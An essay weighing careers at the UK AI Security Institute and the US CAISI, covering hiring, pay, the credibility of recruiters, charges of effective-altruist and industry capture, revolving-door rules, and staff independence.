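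The evidence for technical posts at the UK AISI supports the opposite view. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains why the commission let the institute make some appointments without the usual open competition. The institute's parent department had argued that the roles needed specialist skills that "could not be found across government". Leading AI researchers also expected to start work about a week after applying. The commission first approved a small number of appointments, on conditions that included technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised the limit.

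This makes slow government hiring, a concern raised in one of the replies to Akash, less of an obstacle for at least some posts in London. It is weaker evidence about replaceability. The department was arguing for an exemption, so it had reason to stress the shortage, and skills missing from the civil service may be plentiful outside it. The institute can also recruit technical staff from almost any country, so its pool of possible runners-up is much larger than the British job market.

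Senior posts look harder to fill. Irving asked experienced research directors to come and do his job, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board invited expressions of interest from potential research directors. Several of the board's eight listings were open invitations of this kind. They may mean that the institute would create a post for the right person, which would fit the third row of the table better than the first. They may equally mean that managers want a list of names for later. Other listings were for ordinary vacancies, such as a senior software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks, but an open vacancy does not show that the institute has struggled to fill it. If a candidate for research director turned the job down, the institute might find nobody else, or it might persuade another excellent scientist a few months later.

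### Pay

Most technical offers at the UK AISI are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a copy of one of its job advertisements on Jobs Radar. The total combines a base salary with a technical allowance. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance, so two people with the same total can get quite different pensions.

That compares well with pay for other public-interest research in Britain. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. Policy and operations staff earn much less. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a UK AISI job, *Strategy and Delivery Adviser*, at £44,620 to £52,090. The listing closed in July.

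Some institute staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, which suggests that labs pay far more. The pay gap deters many people who might otherwise take a technical job at the institute, so those who do accept are harder to replace. But someone on a lab salary could donate a large part of it. If the donations would pay for another good researcher at a nonprofit, they count in favor of the lab job, but only if the person actually makes them.

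### Who is making the case

Irving and Bloom know the institute far better than outside critics, but both were recruiting when they praised it. Each of Irving's essays ends by encouraging readers to apply, and Bloom's argument began as a job advertisement. The AI Security Institute's formal *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, goes further and calls the institute "the best place to shape both AI development and government action". Lab researchers have a similar interest. *Reasons for and against* is unusually balanced, but its author had already accepted the lab's offer.

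None of this makes their reasons wrong, and Irving's admission about independent research went against both his old employer and his own earlier judgement. The larger problem is that EA Forum posts from 2025 or 2026 by people who turned down an institute job, or left one unhappy, are hard to find. Former staff who speak publicly often still work on the same problems. For example, Peter Wallich was a senior adviser at the UK AISI before he joined the Constellation Institute, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* features him as an expert on preparing the state for advanced AI. It would help someone with an offer to speak privately to two or three people who have left, and to ask the hiring manager which of the team's findings a company or a minister acted on in the past year.

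## Moves between labs and government, and the charge of effective altruist capture

Applicants usually ask what they could achieve at an institute, while critics question the loyalties of its staff. The critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. Ideological capture means people who share one outlook, here the effective altruist worry about an AI catastrophe, control what the institute works on. Industry capture means the institute serves the companies it is supposed to examine.

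Ties to labs and ties to EA would normally bias an institute in opposite directions. Staff who expect AI to wipe out humanity may be tempted to exaggerate what a new model can do, while staff who hope for a job at the lab that built it may be tempted to understate it. Critics often make both charges at once, partly because many of the people they accuse have both taken EA money and worked at labs.

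Each charge needs its own evidence. An ideologically captured institute might give grants to allies without competition, or neglect a risk that its own scientists think is serious. In an institute captured by industry, staff might soften findings after the company has seen them, or test a model while holding shares in its developer. Knowing a person's friends, former employers and funders can help a reporter decide where to look, but these connections don't show that anything improper happened. Most of the published evidence is about such connections.

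### Early reports from Washington and London

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of 80,000 Hours, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. An EA Forum user found two charges in the coverage, that the fellows might be sympathetic to the big labs and that they might care about long-term risks that don't matter yet.

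Fellowships are a common route to working in Congress, and technology companies have also paid for some of them. Funders get some say in who is selected, but the funding isn't evidence of what the fellows did once they worked there.

Later the same month, a British investigation traced the connections of people at the body that became the UK AISI. It appeared in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier from the journalism nonprofit The Citizens, and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the body's advisory board, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. David Krueger, one of the body's two listed expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies and worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to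 OpenAI, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director.

Byline Times also linked the two charges by suggesting that fear of a future catastrophe suits the big companies, because it draws attention away from the harm they already do and helps them shut out competitors. This could be true of the companies without being true of the Taskforce's staff, and the article doesn't identify a decision that anyone's connections changed. But it did expose a lack of openness. The Taskforce had promised that all its appointments would comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but the department did not reply when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice.

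### The appointment of Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that Christiano was about to join the US AI Safety Institute and that staff members and scientists at its parent agency, NIST, had threatened to resign. They feared that his association with EA would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed people with "direct knowledge of the situation". One of them also said that the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing. The choice had supposedly come straight from Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary.

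The complaint about the hiring process is closer to evidence of capture than the complaint about Christiano's beliefs, since a captured body might well skip its usual checks for an ally. But the government also had an innocent reason to hurry. Biden's executive order on AI set tight deadlines, and Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that a quick hire should be celebrated. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Kaushik also understood the scientists' unease about measuring hypothetical risks, and he wanted Raimondo to reconsider if the appointment would drive away NIST's best people.

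Readers of the EA Forum argued over whether the story supported its headline. One thought it didn't and suspected that the sources didn't work at NIST. Another suggested that the sources might be hiding where they worked to avoid being traced. A reader who thought "revolt" a fair word put the chance that the report was broadly right above 50%, but conceded that it would be clearly misleading if only one or two people had threatened to leave. Nobody in the thread knew how many had, and VentureBeat hadn't given a number. Some people at NIST were probably unhappy, but two anonymous sources are not enough to establish a revolt.

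The story spread anyway. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called it a "mutiny" and presented it as part of a much wider pattern of EA influence over American policy. The outlet later corrected its account of the RAND Corporation's role in Biden's executive order.

In April Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later launched the testing project that became METR.

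EA donors had funded AI safety research for years, so a government that wanted experienced testers in 2024 could hardly avoid people with EA connections. This is enough to explain the appointment without assuming a plot. It doesn't fully answer the NIST scientists' objection, because a field's early funders also influence which risks its experts learn to measure.

But elected governments have had little trouble changing the institutes' direction. In 2025 the Trump administration gave the US institute new priorities, and Britain removed bias and disinformation from the UK AISI's remit. Critics had feared this kind of narrowing in 2023, but the British government announced it openly, and ministers can care about security without being persuaded by effective altruists.

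### Collin Burns and the attacks of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within a week. Accounts of the reason differ. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, though an earlier version had said that Burns would leave the centre. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

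The Post's explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the department's public statement doesn't confirm it, and it is a little odd that the White House learned so late where its new director had last worked. Neither account mentions effective altruism, and if the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of his former employer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration, resigned after about three months.

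The administration's attacks on effective altruism itself came mainly from people outside the Commerce Department. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reported that his evidence was polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is almost no evidence of one funder's influence. Fortune also printed a reply that the money supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

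The attacks became more frequent in September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. News coverage that month also quoted Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but the phrase comes from his earlier statement on the dispute with Anthropic, which the EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces.

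Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The campaign may not be working, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In their quoted remarks, the officials don't name any decision by an institute that effective altruists had distorted. The administration objects to slowing AI down and now uses "effective altruism" as a name for the people who want to.

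### The revolving door

Concerns about industry capture begin with people moving between AI labs and government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AISI, and Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the US institute. Others have moved the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's former director, joined Anthropic in 2025, after her staff had tested its models. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

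The movement of staff between labs and government benefits the institutes, since someone who has trained models at a lab knows where the weaknesses are likely to be. It can also bias the institutes' work. New staff may arrive with shares in a company or loyalty to old colleagues, and staff who want to work at a lab later may avoid annoying it.

Critics also see conflicts of interest in less direct ties to the labs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded. Both had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and they worked on policies that Anthropic supported. The hiring arrangement deserved scrutiny, but Anthropic's support for the policies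 does not prove that the company bought influence over them.

Even staff with no such ties depend on the labs for models to test. In 2023 the British body's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep model access" for its researchers. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) praised the American centre for partnering with the leading labs and becoming a trusted resource for them. An institute that published a harsh result could lose that trust. There is no public evidence, though, that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI to punish it.

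The same letter credited the American centre with publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. A captured institute might well publicise the weaknesses of its partners' foreign rivals and keep quiet about the partners' own. But any government that sees AI as a contest with China might do the same, so this pattern is hard to interpret.

### Rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs

Britain controls moves out of government through the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. Permanent secretaries and directors general, the top two ranks of the civil service, must apply before taking any new job within two years of leaving. They should not accept or announce the job until they have approval. Cabinet Office guidance says the rules cover every civil servant, but the process is lighter for lower ranks.

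The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, now advises on the most senior cases. Since 13 October 2025 it has published its advice once the person takes up the job or the appointment becomes public (*Advising on exits*, 2025). Departments handle the lower grades, which include nearly all of the UK AISI's researchers. In April 2026 the commission began its first audit of how departments handle these cases (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). Three months later another watchdog, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, said that the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for people who break the rules (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). At present, people who break them probably face little threat of punishment.

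Public disclosure is also mostly limited to senior people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a register of interests for Ian Hogarth, the UK AISI's first chair. It records, for instance, that his spouse had invested in companies the department judged to be outside the scope of the institute's work. Ordinary researchers don't normally appear in such registers, so outsiders have to trust that managers have checked them for conflicts of interest.

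American law is stricter about conflicts of interest during government service. With limited exceptions, it is a crime for federal officials to work on a matter in which they or their spouse have a financial interest. The ban also covers matters in which a company they are negotiating a job with has a financial interest, so a CAISI tester in job talks with OpenAI would have to stop working on OpenAI's models. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year.

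Former officials can usually work for a lab, but they may never represent it to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part as officials. The most senior must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. These rules deal with favours that officials do for companies, but nobody can prove that a tester wrote a gentler report in the hope of a job two years later.

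### Are the staff independent?

Joseph Bloom of the UK AISI answered this concern in the same LessWrong exchange where he defended the institute's impact. He wrote that government staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and that many senior staff have no strong need to impress a lab because they could be working at one and have chosen not to. He conceded that the hope of a lab job might motivate some junior staff. He thought the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out.

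Turning down a multimillion-dollar package is good evidence that someone isn't working mainly for money. It is weaker evidence of what they will do later, because a person who could join a lab today can probably join one next year. Bloom's answer is also about individuals, whose integrity wouldn't help the institute if a company stopped sending it models.

The institute's public record is more reassuring. It has let reporters watch its red team at work, and it wrote frankly to the Prime Minister about the limits of current safety techniques. A body that served the labs would be unlikely to have volunteered that. But outsiders see only part of its work and can't tell whether it holds back its most damaging findings.

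A newer argument links the two kinds of capture. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. If so, an institute that hired many effective altruists could become sympathetic to the industry even if none of them owned shares in AI companies.

Anthropic is the obvious example. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists some of its ties to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign a well-known EA pledge to give to charity, and he once shared a house with Christiano. When the post appeared, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company. Scribner notes that Amodei has not identified as an effective altruist. Even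 so, a tester could easily have friends and funders in common with him, and no conflict-of-interest form would pick up most of these ties.

Many effective altruists strongly oppose what the labs are doing. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a campaigner gave up on persuading forum members she saw as on the industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader objected that he was donating to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Another reply cited a survey in which only 5% of EA Forum users wanted to accelerate AI. Survey answers don't rule out influence from friendships or funding, but they make it unreasonable to assume that a tester from this community wants the labs to pass.

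### What this means for applicants

In the United States, having worked at Anthropic seems to put someone's job at more risk than an interest in effective altruism does, and Burns was a director, not a tester. But the White House has become more hostile to the movement, and CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). New hires are also on probation. A post there could end suddenly for someone with well-known EA ties, so it would be sensible for such an applicant to keep another option open. In Britain, the institute kept growing despite the accusations of 2023, and ministers have not run a comparable campaign.

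One more researcher with EA ties will hardly change an institute's reputation, but a team drawn mostly from one community is easy to attack and more likely to share blind spots. If the runner-up for a job is nearly as good and comes from outside EA, the institute may therefore be better off hiring that person. Forlini reports that some people also fear the attacks on EA will break up the emerging cross-party agreement on AI rules.

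Choosing a nonprofit instead doesn't avoid such criticism. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the American advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and also attacks its chief executive for supporting open borders.

Applicants can deal with some conflicts of interest before they start. Selling shares in a lab removes the direct financial interest, but shares in a private company may take time to sell, so it makes sense to tell the institute about them early. Disclosing past employers and grants lets a manager assign someone else to a model when necessary. Hiding EA ties is likely to make things worse, because old forum posts and grant announcements are easy to find.

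Neither measure can remove a belief about how dangerous AI is, or a wish to work at a lab one day. Good research habits help more with these. Bloom says his team writes down its predictions before doing the research, and tries to separate what it observed from what it concluded. If a team publishes those predictions along with the results, a sceptic can check the work without trusting the people who did it.
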